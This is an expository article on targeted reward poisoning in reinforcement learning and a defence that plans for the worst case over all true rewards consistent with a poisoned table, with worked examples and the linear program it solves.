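# Defending a reinforcement learner whose rewards may have been poisoned toward a target policy

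## Rewards, policies and the attack that installs a target policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, takes a series of actions and receives a number, the reward, for each. It tries to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. In a reward poisoning attack, someone alters the rewards the learner trains on. The learner still works correctly, but the false rewards lead it to settle on behaviour it would not have chosen under the real ones. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks that behaviour in advance and edits the rewards until it looks like the best available.

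An attacker has an opportunity to poison rewards wherever they come from people or systems that the learner's owner does not control. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) mention recommendation systems that treat clicks and purchases as reward, and chatbots that learn from the sentiment of users' replies, where a hostile user can answer a compliment with anger. Their real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks soon after its release. The example fits only loosely, since nobody edited a table of rewards. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) add human feedback and training on an untrusted simulator, where someone else can tamper with the reward channel.

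Most research on reward poisoning is about designing attacks. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023) instead study what a learner can still achieve when it has only the altered rewards. The journal article differs considerably from the preprint of the same title (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021), but both use the same setting and basic attack.

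### The decision problem

The standard model of the learner's situation is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a) for each state-action pair, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a probability distribution σ over starting states. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example with two states and two actions, stay and move. Staying earns 1, moving earns 0, and γ is 0.9.

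A policy π gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action there. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The score of a policy is its expected discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ:

ρ(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₁, a₁) + γ R(s₂, a₂) + γ² R(s₃, a₃) + … ]

The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the rewards at each step. In the two-state example, the policy that always stays scores 1 and the one that always moves scores 0.

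The same quantity has a second form, and nearly all the mathematics of the attack and the defence runs through it. The occupancy measure ψ of a policy records the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair. Its entries are non-negative and sum to one. Take the policy that always moves, starting in the first state: it spends about 0.526 of its discounted time moving out of the first state, 0.474 moving out of the second, and none staying. (The first state gets the larger share because the run begins there and early steps weigh more.) The score is then the inner product of occupancy and reward, meaning that one multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up:

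ρ(π) = ⟨ψ, R⟩ = Σ ψ(s, a) · R(s, a), summed over all state-action pairs

A policy's score depends on its behavior only through ψ and on the rewards only through R. Adding 2 to the reward of one pair raises each policy's score by twice the share of time the policy spends on that pair, so the score of a policy that never uses the pair stays the same.

Not every table of shares is a possible occupancy measure, because the transitions restrict where a policy can be. The Bellman flow constraints express the restriction. For every state s,

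Σ ψ(s, a) over actions a = (1 − γ) σ(s) + γ Σ P(s̃, ã, s) · ψ(s̃, ã) over all pairs (s̃, ã)

Time spent in a state equals the share that starts there plus the discounted share that flows in. These equations are linear in ψ. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, together with non-negativity, they define a convex polytope, a flat-faced solid with one dimension for each state-action pair. The best policy can therefore be found with a linear program that maximizes ⟨ψ, R⟩ over the polytope. *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022) credits this formulation to Manne in 1960. The policy corresponding to an occupancy measure ψ takes action a in state s with probability ψ(s, a) divided by the total for that state.

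### What the learner has and what it lacks

The learner in this setting receives a complete table of rewards, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the starting distribution, and computes a policy from them without exploring. The reward table can come from logged experience. For example, the learner that Ma and colleagues attack averages the recorded rewards for each state-action pair, estimates the transitions from the same log, and plans as if both estimates were exact.

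The true reward R, from before any tampering, determines how well the learner does, but the learner never sees it. It sees only the poisoned reward R̂, the reward table produced by the attack. The learner is also not told the attacker's target policy π† or the strength of the attack, but it can easily recover π†, because a successful attack makes π† the only optimal policy under R̂.

The attacker knows much more. In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) assume that the attacker knows both the true rewards and the transition probabilities, as is usual in this literature. The attacker doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm, but must be sure that the learner will optimize whatever table it gets.

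An undefended learner does that and adopts the target policy. Both versions of Banihashem and colleagues' work illustrate the damage with a chain of four states, where the learner chooses to go left or right and moves in the chosen direction 90% of the time. The best policy has a true score of 0.34. The attacker wants the learner to go right everywhere, which has a true score of −0.42. The attack changes four of the eight rewards, none by more than 0.7. Under the changed rewards, always going right scores 0.11 and the originally best policy scores −0.03. The loss can be larger than in this example, because the set-up places no lower limit on the true score of the policy the attacker targets.

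### The least-cost attack

Many poisoned tables would install the same target policy. An attacker who wants to avoid notice has a reason to choose the one that departs least from the truth, and Rakhsha and colleagues give stealth as the motive for minimizing the change. With Euclidean distance as the measure, the attacker solves this problem:

minimize ‖R′ − R‖₂ over all reward tables R′

subject to ρ′(π†) ≥ ρ′(π) + ε for every deterministic policy π other than π†

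Here ρ′ is the score under the candidate table R′, and the solution is the poisoned reward R̂. The margin ε is the amount by which the target policy must outscore every other policy. As Ma and colleagues explain, if the target policy only had to score strictly higher, any successful edit could be made slightly smaller and still succeed, so there would be no smallest edit. A fixed positive margin avoids this problem. It also makes the target policy the unique optimum, so the learner cannot choose a different policy because of a tie.

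Scores are linear in the rewards, so the reward tables that satisfy every constraint form a convex region with flat sides. The attack moves the true reward to the nearest point of that region, which is unique for Euclidean distance. The 2021 preprint of Banihashem and colleagues considers only Euclidean distance, while the 2023 version also covers attackers that minimize other quantities.

An attacker who can set the rewards to any value can install any policy. Ma and colleagues prove this with a reward table that ignores the true rewards and assigns (1 − γ)ε to the target action in every state and −γε to every other action. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the target action earns 0.1 and any other action earns −0.9. Always taking the target action is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. Taking another action once and the target action from then on is worth −0.9 + 0.9 = 0, so the target action is better by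 1 in every state.

The smallest attack that installs the target policy usually changes the rewards far less than a wholesale rewrite would. In the two-state example, where the target is to always move, it swaps the 1s and 0s, a change with a Euclidean norm of 2. In a grid world where the target is a different route to the goal, Ma and colleagues report a change with a norm of about 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. The larger edits are near the start, where rewards count more toward the return. For a simulated vehicle, the change had a norm of 0.73, spread over 400 logged rewards, compared with 112.94 for the originals. The size of the rewards may therefore not reveal the attack.

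This result depends on the attacker being free to set any reward. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues keep rewards bounded and require the attacker's total edits to grow more slowly than the number of training episodes. Under those limits, the attack fails for some target policies in some environments, even when the learner has no defence.

### Why neighbour policies are enough

As written, the attack problem has one constraint for every deterministic policy other than the target, which makes |A|^|S| − 1 constraints for |A| actions and |S| states. That is 15 constraints for the four-state chain and about 69 billion for a grid world with 18 states and 4 actions, like those Banihashem and colleagues use in their 2023 simulations.

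Rakhsha and colleagues show that almost all of these are redundant. A neighbour of the target policy is a policy that takes a different action from it in exactly one state. There are |S| · (|A| − 1) neighbours, or 54 in the grid world. If the target policy outscores each of them by the margin, it outscores every other deterministic policy by the margin.

The proof has two steps. Write Q(s, a) for the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. For the neighbour that takes action a in state s, the difference in scores is

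ρ(π†) − ρ(neighbour) = μ(s) · [ Q(s, π†(s)) − Q(s, a) ]

where μ(s) is the share of time the neighbour spends in s. If the left side is positive and μ(s) is positive, the bracket is positive too. The target action is then strictly better than any alternative in every state, which makes the target policy the unique optimum.

This shows that the target policy beats every other policy, but not by how much. Suppose a rival policy differs from the target policy in several states. Because the target policy beats it, switching back to the target action in at least one of those states improves the rival. Repeating this never lowers the score, and it eventually produces a policy that differs from the target in only one state, which is a neighbour. The target policy beats that neighbour by at least the margin, so it also beats the original rival, which scored no higher than the neighbour, by at least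 the margin.

Both steps rely on every policy spending some time in every state. An environment with this property is called ergodic, and without it the attack problem may have no solution. Suppose that in the two-state example every run starts in the first state and the attacker wants the learner to always stay. The target policy never reaches the second state, and neither does the neighbour that stays in the first state but would move in the second. The two policies therefore have identical scores under any rewards, so no edit can produce a positive margin between them. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by setting their margin on Q, which compares actions even in states that the policy never visits, rather than on the score. Banihashem and colleagues keep the margin on scores and assume ergodicity. When they borrowed the grid world of Ma and colleagues for the 2023 version, they had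 to give each action a 10% chance of failing and sending the learner to a random state.

### An example with three actions

With a single state, the score of a policy that always takes the same action is that action's reward. In a simple example of the attack, the true rewards of actions A, B and C are 10, 3 and 9, the target is B, and the margin is 1. This reduces a seven-action example in the 2023 article by Banihashem and colleagues to the three actions whose rewards the attack changes.

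The target policy has two neighbours, always A and always C, so the attacker needs B to end up at least 1 above both. Say B's poisoned reward is b. The cheapest way to comply is to lower A and C to exactly b − 1 and no further, as long as b − 1 lies below their true values. The squared cost is then

(b − 3)² + (11 − b)² + (10 − b)²

which is smallest at b = (3 + 11 + 10) / 3 = 8.

| Action | True reward | Poisoned reward | Change |
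|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| B (target) | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| C | 9 | 7 | −2 |

The total change to the rewards is √(9 + 25 + 4) = √38, about 6.16. Raising B alone to 11 would take a change of 8, and lowering A and C to 2 while leaving B at 3 would take √113, about 10.63. Squaring gives large single edits more weight, so the smallest attack spreads the change over all three rewards. It leaves the other four actions of the original example alone, because their rewards are already 7 or less and B's is now 8.

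The learner now sees rewards of 7, 8 and 7, so it picks B and expects 8 per step. It gets 3, when A would have given it 10. If B's true reward were −990 instead of 3, the same calculation would give poisoned rewards of −324, −323 and −324. The learner would still pick B, and would lose 1,000 per step compared with A.

The second of the cruder attacks is useful when the learner is still learning and the attacker must falsify each reward as it comes in. An attacker who changes the reward for B must do so every time the learner takes B, which after a successful attack is nearly always. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore have the attacker leave the target policy's own rewards alone in this setting and edit only the others, so that it alters a reward only when the learner departs from the target policy. When the learner instead receives a finished table, it doesn't matter how often the learner takes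 each action, and the 7, 8, 7 attack makes the smaller change.

### Three ways to respond

A defender who suspects the table has been altered can try to find the edits and remove them. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, this usually means discarding outliers from the training data. This works only if altered entries look different from unaltered ones, and the numbers 7, 8 and 7 don't look unusual.

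Another defence is a learning algorithm that tolerates a certain amount of corruption wherever it occurs. Work on such algorithms typically assumes that the adversary can corrupt a limited number of training episodes in any way, and the guarantee depends on that limit. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys both approaches, along with adversarial training, in which the learner practises against attacks.

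Banihashem and colleagues assume that the attacker made the smallest change to the rewards that would install the target policy. They work out which true rewards could have led to the poisoned table, then choose the policy whose worst score over those possibilities is highest, rather than removing or capping the edits.

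## The possible true rewards and the policy that is best in the worst case

The defence of Banihashem and colleagues starts from the consistent set: all the true rewards that would have led a least-cost attacker to the observed table. The shape of this set depends on the margin ε and on how the attacker measures the size of a change. In the basic case, which the 2021 preprint and the 2023 article solve in the same way, the attacker uses Euclidean distance and the defender knows the margin. (Other measures can make the problem much harder, and a wrong guess at the margin has costs of its own.)

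### Working backwards from 7, 8, 7

In the three-action example, the learner sees rewards of 7, 8 and 7 for actions A, B and C, and the margin is 1. The true rewards could be 10, 3 and 9, since the attack would change them to the observed values. They could also be 7, 8 and 7, because B would already lead by the margin and the attacker would have no reason to change anything.

Other tables are ruled out because they would have led the learner to see different rewards. If the true rewards were 5, 10 and 7, the attacker would again change nothing, and the learner would see 5, 10 and 7. If they were 10, 8 and 7, the smallest successful attack would lower A by 1.5, raise B by 1.5 and leave C alone, so the learner would see 8.5, 9.5 and 7.

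The tables that remain all have the form

(7 + a, 8 − a − b, 7 + b), with a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0

Here the attacker lowered A's reward by a, lowered C's by b, and raised B's by a + b. The true rewards 10, 3 and 9 correspond to a = 3 and b = 2.

The attacker minimizes the sum of the squared changes to A, B and C, so the rise in B must equal the combined fall in A and C. Raising B slightly further increases the sum in proportion to how far B has already moved. It also lets the attacker lower A and C by less, which decreases the sum in proportion to how far those two have moved in total. At the minimum, the increase and the decrease are equal.

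### The consistent set in general

With many states the argument is the same, but occupancy measures take over the role of single actions. For a state s and an action a other than the target action, let D(s, a) be the occupancy measure of the neighbour policy that takes a in s, minus the occupancy measure of the target policy. D(s, a) is a table with one number for each state-action pair. Its inner product with a reward table is the neighbour's score minus the target policy's score, so the attack problem becomes

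minimize ½ ‖R′ − R‖₂² over all reward tables R′

subject to ⟨D(s, a), R′⟩ ≤ −ε for every state s and every action a other than π†(s)

Squaring and halving the distance doesn't change the solution, and it makes the derivatives simpler.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are the standard test of whether a point solves an optimization problem with constraints. When the objective is convex and the constraints are linear, as here, a point passes the test exactly when it is a solution. For the poisoned reward R̂ to be the solution, it must satisfy the constraints, and there must be a multiplier α(s, a) ≥ 0 for each constraint such that

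R̂ − R + Σ α(s, a) · D(s, a) = 0

α(s, a) · ( ⟨D(s, a), R̂⟩ + ε ) = 0 for every constraint

The defender already knows that R̂ satisfies the constraints, because a successful attack produced it. The second equation says that a multiplier can be positive only if its neighbour policy falls short of the target policy by exactly ε under the poisoned reward, which is what makes a pair tied. Rearranging the first equation then gives the consistent set:

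R = R̂ + Σ α(s, a) · D(s, a), summed over the tied pairs, with every α(s, a) ≥ 0

One can also check directly that any such R leads to R̂. Take any other table R′ that satisfies the attacker's constraints. For a tied pair, ⟨D(s, a), R̂⟩ equals −ε and ⟨D(s, a), R′⟩ is at most −ε, so ⟨D(s, a), R′ − R̂⟩ is zero or negative. Since R − R̂ is a sum of non-negative multiples of these D(s, a), the inner product ⟨R − R̂, R′ − R̂⟩ is also zero or negative. Expanding the square,

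‖R′ − R‖² = ‖R′ − R̂‖² + ‖R − R̂‖² − 2 ⟨R − R̂, R′ − R̂⟩ ≥ ‖R − R̂‖²

so R′ is at least as far from R as R̂ is. An attacker who started from R would have chosen R̂.

Untied pairs drop out of the sum because the attacker makes the smallest edit that achieves every required margin. Suppose a neighbour falls short of the target policy by more than the margin, and part of the edit served only to hold that neighbour down. The attacker could then have undone a little of that part, kept every required margin, and ended closer to the true rewards, so the edit would not have been the smallest.

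The consistent set is a cone with its tip at the poisoned table. It contains every table that can be reached from the tip by moving any distance along the directions D(s, a) of one or more tied pairs. Among these directions, only D(s, a) has a non-zero entry at (s, a), so no direction is a combination of the others, and the cone has as many dimensions as there are tied pairs. If there are no tied pairs, the cone is just its tip, and the table the learner received must be the true one.

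The cone is unbounded because nothing limits how much the attacker can change the rewards. If an edit is the smallest that works for one true table and produces R̂, then an edit a thousand times as large in the same direction is the smallest that works for another true table and also produces R̂. In the three-action example, the attack also turns true rewards of 1007, −1992 and 1007 into 7, 8 and 7 (here a and b are both 1,000). The poisoned table therefore narrows down the direction of the attacker's change but not its size.

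Even so, the defender can draw some firm conclusions about individual rewards. Among the non-target actions, D(s, a) has a non-zero entry only at its own pair, and that entry is positive. It follows that

- a non-target action whose pair is untied has exactly the true reward that the table shows;
- a non-target action whose pair is tied has a true reward at least as high as the table shows;
- a target action can have a true reward above or below the one in the table, since the attack may move it either way.

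The entries of each D(s, a) also sum to zero, because D(s, a) is the difference between two occupancy measures that each sum to one. A least-cost attack of this kind therefore leaves the sum of all rewards unchanged. In the three-action example, the true rewards 10, 3 and 9 add up to 22, and so do the poisoned rewards 7, 8 and 7.

### The worst case of a single policy

The true reward lies somewhere in the cone, and the defender has no probabilities for its different parts. Banihashem and colleagues therefore judge each policy by its lowest score over the whole set, and look for the policy that does best by this standard:

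maximize over policies π: the minimum of ⟨ψ, R⟩ over all R in the consistent set

where ψ is the occupancy measure of π. Planning for the worst of several possible reward functions is an established technique. As Banihashem and colleagues point out, earlier work typically takes the set of possibilities as given, whereas here the defender derives it from the poisoned table.

An unbounded set looks like a poor starting point for worst-case planning, since some rewards in it are arbitrarily bad. But the cone's simple shape makes the inner minimum easy to find. Substituting the formula for R into the score gives

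ρ(π) = ρ̂(π) + Σ α(s, a) · ⟨D(s, a), ψ⟩, summed over the tied pairs

The true score is the poisoned score plus a correction. The policy's alignment with the direction D(s, a) is defined as ⟨D(s, a), ψ⟩. The defender can compute every alignment, and only the multipliers α(s, a) are unknown.

The key lemma, which appears in both versions, states that

- if a policy's alignment with the direction of every tied pair is zero or positive, its worst-case score is its poisoned score ρ̂(π);
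- if its alignment with any of these directions is negative, its worst-case score is minus infinity.

The first part holds because every term of the correction is a non-negative multiplier times a non-negative alignment, so the true score is at least ρ̂(π) for every reward in the set. The score equals ρ̂(π) when all the multipliers are zero. The set includes this case because it contains the poisoned table itself, so the minimum is exactly ρ̂(π).

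For the second part, we pick a tied pair with a negative alignment and set its multiplier to t and the others to zero. The resulting reward is in the set however large t is. The policy's score under this reward is ρ̂(π) plus t times a negative number, so the score decreases without bound as t grows.

Since D(s, a) is a difference of two occupancy measures, the alignment of π is the inner product of ψ with the neighbour's occupancy, minus the inner product of ψ with the target policy's occupancy. Each inner product measures how much two policies overlap in the time they spend on each state-action pair. A policy has a finite worst case only if it overlaps with the neighbour of each tied pair at least as much as with the target policy.

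In the three-action example, D is (1, −1, 0) for action A and (0, −1, 1) for action C. Consider some simple policies:

| Policy | Poisoned score | Alignment for A | Alignment for C | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B (the target) | 8 | −1 | −1 | −∞ |
| Always A | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| A or B with equal chance | 7.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −∞ |
| A or C with equal chance | 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 |

The policy that splits its choices between A and B fails because the attacker may have changed only the rewards of B and C. The true rewards would then be (7, 8 − b, 7 + b), where b could be very large. The policy would choose B half the time, and A's reward of 7 would not make up for the loss.

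The target policy sometimes passes the test. Suppose a different action in some rarely visited state makes the learner spend nearly all its time in the state that the target policy already visits most. The neighbour that takes this action can then overlap with the target policy more than the target policy overlaps with itself. If this happens for every tied pair, the target policy's worst-case score is its poisoned score. No policy has a higher poisoned score, so the defender should follow the target policy.

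The lemma also shows that, for any policy with a finite worst case, the reward table the learner received is one of the true rewards that produce that worst case. The constraints on alignment protect the learner against large edits. Among the policies that satisfy them, the learner chooses the one that would do best if nobody had tampered with the rewards.

### The linear program

After the lemma, the max-min problem no longer contains a minimum. The defender discards every policy with a negative alignment and picks the one with the highest poisoned score from the rest. In terms of occupancy measures, this means solving

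maximize ⟨ψ, R̂⟩

subject to the Bellman flow constraints and ψ ≥ 0

and ⟨D(s, a), ψ⟩ ≥ 0 for every tied pair (s, a)

The objective and all the constraints are linear in ψ, so this is a linear program. An undefended learner could solve the first two lines alone to find the best policy for the table. The defence adds one constraint for each tied pair.

At least one policy always satisfies the added constraints. The 2021 preprint proves this with a policy that never takes the target action. This policy has no overlap with the target policy, and its overlap with any neighbour can't be negative, so none of its alignments is negative. The possible occupancy measures also form a closed and bounded set, so the max-min problem has a solution with a finite worst-case score, even though the consistent set is unbounded.

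The defence policy often has to randomize. Without the extra constraints, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but the constraints cut across the polytope of occupancy measures and can create corners that correspond to randomized policies. The mixing is limited because a linear program with a solution has one at a corner, where the number of state-action pairs in use is at most the number of states plus the number of tied pairs. A single tied pair can therefore make the learner mix two actions in one state while it acts deterministically in all the others.

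The full procedure from poisoned table to defence policy is as follows.

1. Find the best policy for the poisoned table by ordinary planning. This is the target policy.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of the target policy and of each of its |S| · (|A| − 1) neighbours, using the known transition probabilities.
3. Compute the poisoned score of each neighbour, and list as tied every pair whose neighbour falls short of the target policy by the margin ε. Because numerical solvers are not exact, Banihashem and colleagues count a gap as equal to ε if it is within 0.0001 of it.
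4. Subtract the target policy's occupancy from that of each tied pair's neighbour to get the directions D(s, a), and solve the linear program.
5. Turn the solution ψ into a policy by dividing each entry by the total for its state.

The last step never divides by zero, because the environment is ergodic.

According to the 2023 article, the procedure's running time is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. Finding one occupancy measure means solving a system of |S| linear equations, which takes on the order of |S|³ operations, so finding all of them takes at most about |S|⁴ · |A|. Most of the running time goes to the linear program, which has |S| · |A| variables and a similar number of constraints, and takes on the order of |S|⁴ · |A|⁴ operations in the worst case.

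Measured running times grow more slowly than this bound. Banihashem and colleagues added states to the four-state chain and timed the attack and the defence on a laptop with 4 gigabytes of memory, averaging over ten runs.

| Number of states | Attack (seconds) | Defence (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 1.83 |

Doubling the number of states from 50 to 100 roughly tripled the time for the defence, whereas the worst-case bound rises by a factor of 16. The defence took longer than the attack partly because the defender must first find the target policy and the tied pairs. The two optimization problems are similar in size, and Banihashem and colleagues expect the defence to be practical wherever the attack is. These timings come from problems in which a computer can list every state and every transition probability is known,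 so they are weak evidence about problems too large for a table.

### The best policy for 7, 8, 7

The three-action example is small enough to solve by hand. Let p, q and r be the probabilities of taking A, B and C. The score under a true reward of the form (7 + a, 8 − a − b, 7 + b) is

7p + 8q + 7r + a (p − q) + b (r − q)

If q is larger than p, increasing a lowers the score without limit, and if q is larger than r, increasing b does the same. The learner therefore must not take B more often than either A or C, so q ≤ p and q ≤ r. Under these constraints, the worst-case score is 7p + 8q + 7r, which equals 7 + q because the probabilities sum to one. The learner should make q as large as the constraints allow, which is 1/3.

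The defence policy takes each action a third of the time, so p, q and r are equal, and a and b drop out of the formula. Its score is therefore (7 + 8 + 7) / 3 = 22/3, or about 7.33, under every reward in the consistent set. For example, it scores 22/3 when the true rewards are 10, 3 and 9, where the target policy scores 3, and when they are 1007, −1992 and 1007, where the target policy scores −1992.

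In the original seven-action example of Banihashem and colleagues, the defence policy is the same. It assigns probability one third to the target action and to each of the two tied actions, and zero to the other four.

The learner keeps taking B, the action that the attacker is promoting, because this raises its worst-case score. A learner that avoided B and split its choices evenly between A and C would score 7 + (a + b)/2. When the true rewards are 10, 3 and 9, that is 9.5, over 2 more than the defence policy's 22/3. But it would score only 7 if the table were genuine, and the max-min standard compares policies by their lowest score, which is 1/3 higher for the defence policy. A defender who was sure that a large attack had taken place would reasonably prefer to drop B.

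### When actions do not affect the next state

The equal split is an instance of a general rule that applies whenever the learner's actions affect its rewards but not which state comes next, so that P(s, a, s′) is the same for every action a. A simple example is a website that shows each visitor one of several offers, when the offer doesn't affect who visits next. In such cases, the share of time μ(s) spent in state s is the same under every policy.

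A neighbour of the target policy now differs from it only in what it does in one state, and not in where it spends its time. The direction D(s, a) has μ(s) at the pair (s, a), −μ(s) at the pair of s and the target action, and zeros everywhere else. The alignment of a policy π works out as

⟨D(s, a), ψ⟩ = μ(s)² · [ probability of a in s − probability of the target action in s ]

which is zero or positive exactly when π takes a at least as often as it takes the target action in that state. No constraint links one state to another, so the linear program splits into a separate small problem for each state.

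In each state, the defence policy chooses only among the target action and the tied actions, each with equal probability. The proofs in both versions start with any policy that meets the constraints and move probability between actions in a state s.

If the policy sometimes takes an action that is neither the target action nor tied, spreading that action's probability evenly over the target and tied actions raises the poisoned score. This is because the action has a lower poisoned reward than the target action or any tied action, since its neighbour falls short of the target policy by more than the margin. The constraints still hold because the target and tied actions all gain the same probability.

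Next, suppose the policy takes some tied action more often than the target action. Spreading the excess evenly over the same group of actions still satisfies the constraints, and it raises the poisoned score because it moves some probability to the target action, which has the highest poisoned reward. A policy that neither change can improve must therefore give every action in the group equal probability.

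The margin ε applies to scores, so the reward gap for a tied action depends on how often the learner is in the state, μ(s). A tied action's poisoned reward is ε / μ(s) below the target action's. Suppose 80% of the website's visitors are existing customers, 20% are new, and the margin is 0.4. An offer to existing customers is tied if its poisoned reward is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 below that of the target offer. For new customers the gap is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. If two offers are tied for existing customers and none for new ones, the defence policy shows existing customers the target offer and the two tied offers a third of the time each, and always shows new customers the target offer.

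Following the attacker's target action for new customers is safe if the attacker behaved as assumed. In a state without tied actions, such as this one, every direction in the cone has zeros, so the table shows the state's true rewards and the target action is the best one.

The defence policy takes tied actions exactly as often as the target action, so all its alignments are zero. Its true score therefore equals its poisoned score for every reward in the consistent set, as in the three-action example.

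### The four-state chain

When actions do affect transitions, the defence policy no longer uses equal probabilities, and in the four-state chain it is very different. The chain's states are numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The learner starts in state 1, and the 10% of moves that fail land it in one of the other three states at random. The true reward depends only on the state: −2.5 in state 1, 0.5 in states 2 and 3, and −0.5 in state 4. The best policy therefore stays around states 2 and 3. The target policy, always going right, takes the learner to state 4 and keeps it there most of the time. The margin is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99.

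Only one pair is tied, going left in state 3. The table lists the four rewards that the attack changes and the matching entries of D for that pair. Those entries follow from the transition probabilities.

| State and action | True reward | Poisoned reward | Entry of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, right | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 3, left | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 3, right | 0.50 | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| 4, right | −0.50 | 0.19 | −0.56 |

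Multiplying the last column by about 1.23 gives the difference between the true and poisoned rewards in every row, as the formula for the consistent set requires. The multiplier is the only quantity the defender can't determine.

In the first row, the attack cuts the reward for going right in state 2 from 0.50 to 0.13, even though that action is part of the target policy. A learner that follows the neighbouring policy of going left in state 3 keeps returning to state 2 and collects the reward there each time, while the target policy passes through state 2 much less often. Lowering that reward therefore hurts the neighbour more than the target policy. A defender who assumed that attackers only raise the rewards of the actions they promote would misread this table.

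With a single tied pair, the linear program has a single extra constraint. Its solution goes right in states 1, 2 and 4, as the attacker wants, but in state 3 it goes left 94% of the time and right 6% of the time. That comes close to the neighbour policy, which always goes left in state 3. (Banihashem and colleagues gave the defender only an upper bound of 0.2 on the margin, which leads to the same policy here as knowing that it is 0.1.)

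The next table compares the defence policy with three others. Banihashem and colleagues report the scores of the target policy, the defence policy and the best policy; the neighbour's scores and all the alignments follow from the same transitions and rewards. (The caption of their illustration swaps the two scores of the target policy, but the table of scores beside it has them the right way round.)

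| Policy | Poisoned score | Alignment | Worst-case score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: always right | 0.11 | −0.43 | −∞ | −0.42 |
| Defence | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Neighbour: always left in state 3 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Best under the true rewards | −0.03 | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.34 |

Each true score is the poisoned score plus 1.23 times the alignment, apart from rounding. For the target policy, this gives 0.11 − 1.23 × 0.43 = −0.42. If the multiplier had been 10, the learner would have seen the same table, but the target policy's true score would have been about −4.2. The defence policy would still have scored 0.03, because its alignment is zero.

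The defence recovers about three fifths of the score the learner lost to the attack, using only what the poisoned table implies about the true rewards. The neighbour policy would have done better, with a true score of 0.14. It scores lower than the defence policy only if the multiplier is below about 0.2, which means an attack less than a sixth as large as the real one, or no attack.

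## What the guarantee promises and what it leaves open

In the four-state chain, the defence policy recovers part of the score lost to the attack. A defender who can't see the true rewards would want three guarantees in advance: a minimum true score, an improvement on the target policy, and a limit on how far the learner ends up below the best policy. The defence always provides the first. Whether it provides the other two depends on the environment and the size of the attack. As before, we assume that the attacker minimizes Euclidean distance and the defender knows the margin.

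### A floor under the true score

The lemma in the previous section implies that the defence policy's true score is never below its poisoned score. Banihashem and colleagues call this lower bound a certificate, since the defender can compute it without knowing how much the attacker changed the rewards. The bound is 22/3 in the three-action example and 0.03 in the chain.

In both examples, the true score equals the floor no matter how large the attack is, so the learner gains nothing from the high rewards the attacker has hidden.

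The guaranteed floor can be low because it depends on the poisoned table, and the best true rewards may be far higher than anything in that table. If the true rewards are 1007, −1992 and 1007, the defence policy avoids the target policy's −1992 but also misses almost all of the available 1007.

The defender can also compute how much poisoned score the defence policy gives up in exchange for the floor. Let g be the target policy's poisoned score minus the defence policy's. When actions don't affect the next state, a state with k tied actions adds ε · k/(k + 1) to g, because always taking one of them would lower the poisoned score by exactly ε, and the equal split takes one with probability k/(k + 1). This is 2/3 in the three-action example, and about 0.27 on the website with a margin of 0.4 and two tied offers for existing customers. The total is always less than |S| · ε, the limit that Banihashem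 and colleagues give in the 2021 preprint.

### When the defence beats the target policy

The formula for true scores from the previous section also gives the defence policy's advantage over the target policy:

ρ(defence) − ρ(π†) = −g + Σ α(s, a) · [ alignment of the defence policy − alignment of π† ], summed over the tied pairs

In the three-action example, this comes to −2/3 + a + b. The defence policy does better when the attacker raises B's reward by more than 2/3. The attack on rewards 10, 3 and 9 raised it by 5, so the advantage is 4.33. In the chain, the defence policy does better when the multiplier exceeds about 0.19, and the real multiplier was 1.23.

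If the attack is small enough, or if nobody altered the rewards at all, the defended learner does worse than it would have by following the target policy. No defence can avoid this, because the rewards the learner sees may be the true ones, and under those rewards the target policy beats every other policy.

Both versions suggest performance relative to the target policy as another goal for a defence. Maximising the worst-case advantage over the target policy doesn't work, because the learner would adopt the target policy itself. That policy's advantage over itself is zero, while every other policy's worst-case advantage is negative. A useful relative goal has to allow some loss under small attacks in return for a gain under large ones.

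Whether large attacks do favour the defence depends on the brackets in the formula. The 2021 preprint states the requirement as a condition on alignments:

alignment of the defence policy ≥ alignment of the target policy, for every tied pair

If the condition holds, no bracket is negative, and the defence policy never scores more than g below the target policy. If the condition fails for some tied pair, then for any number δ, some true reward in the consistent set puts the defence policy at least δ below the target policy (Theorem 4 of the preprint). If the attack used only that pair, with multiplier t, the target policy's lead over the defence policy is g plus t times a positive number, and t has no upper limit.

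If the target policy happens to be very good under the true rewards, the defence policy still scores at least as much as its certificate guarantees, but the learner has moved away from the target policy.

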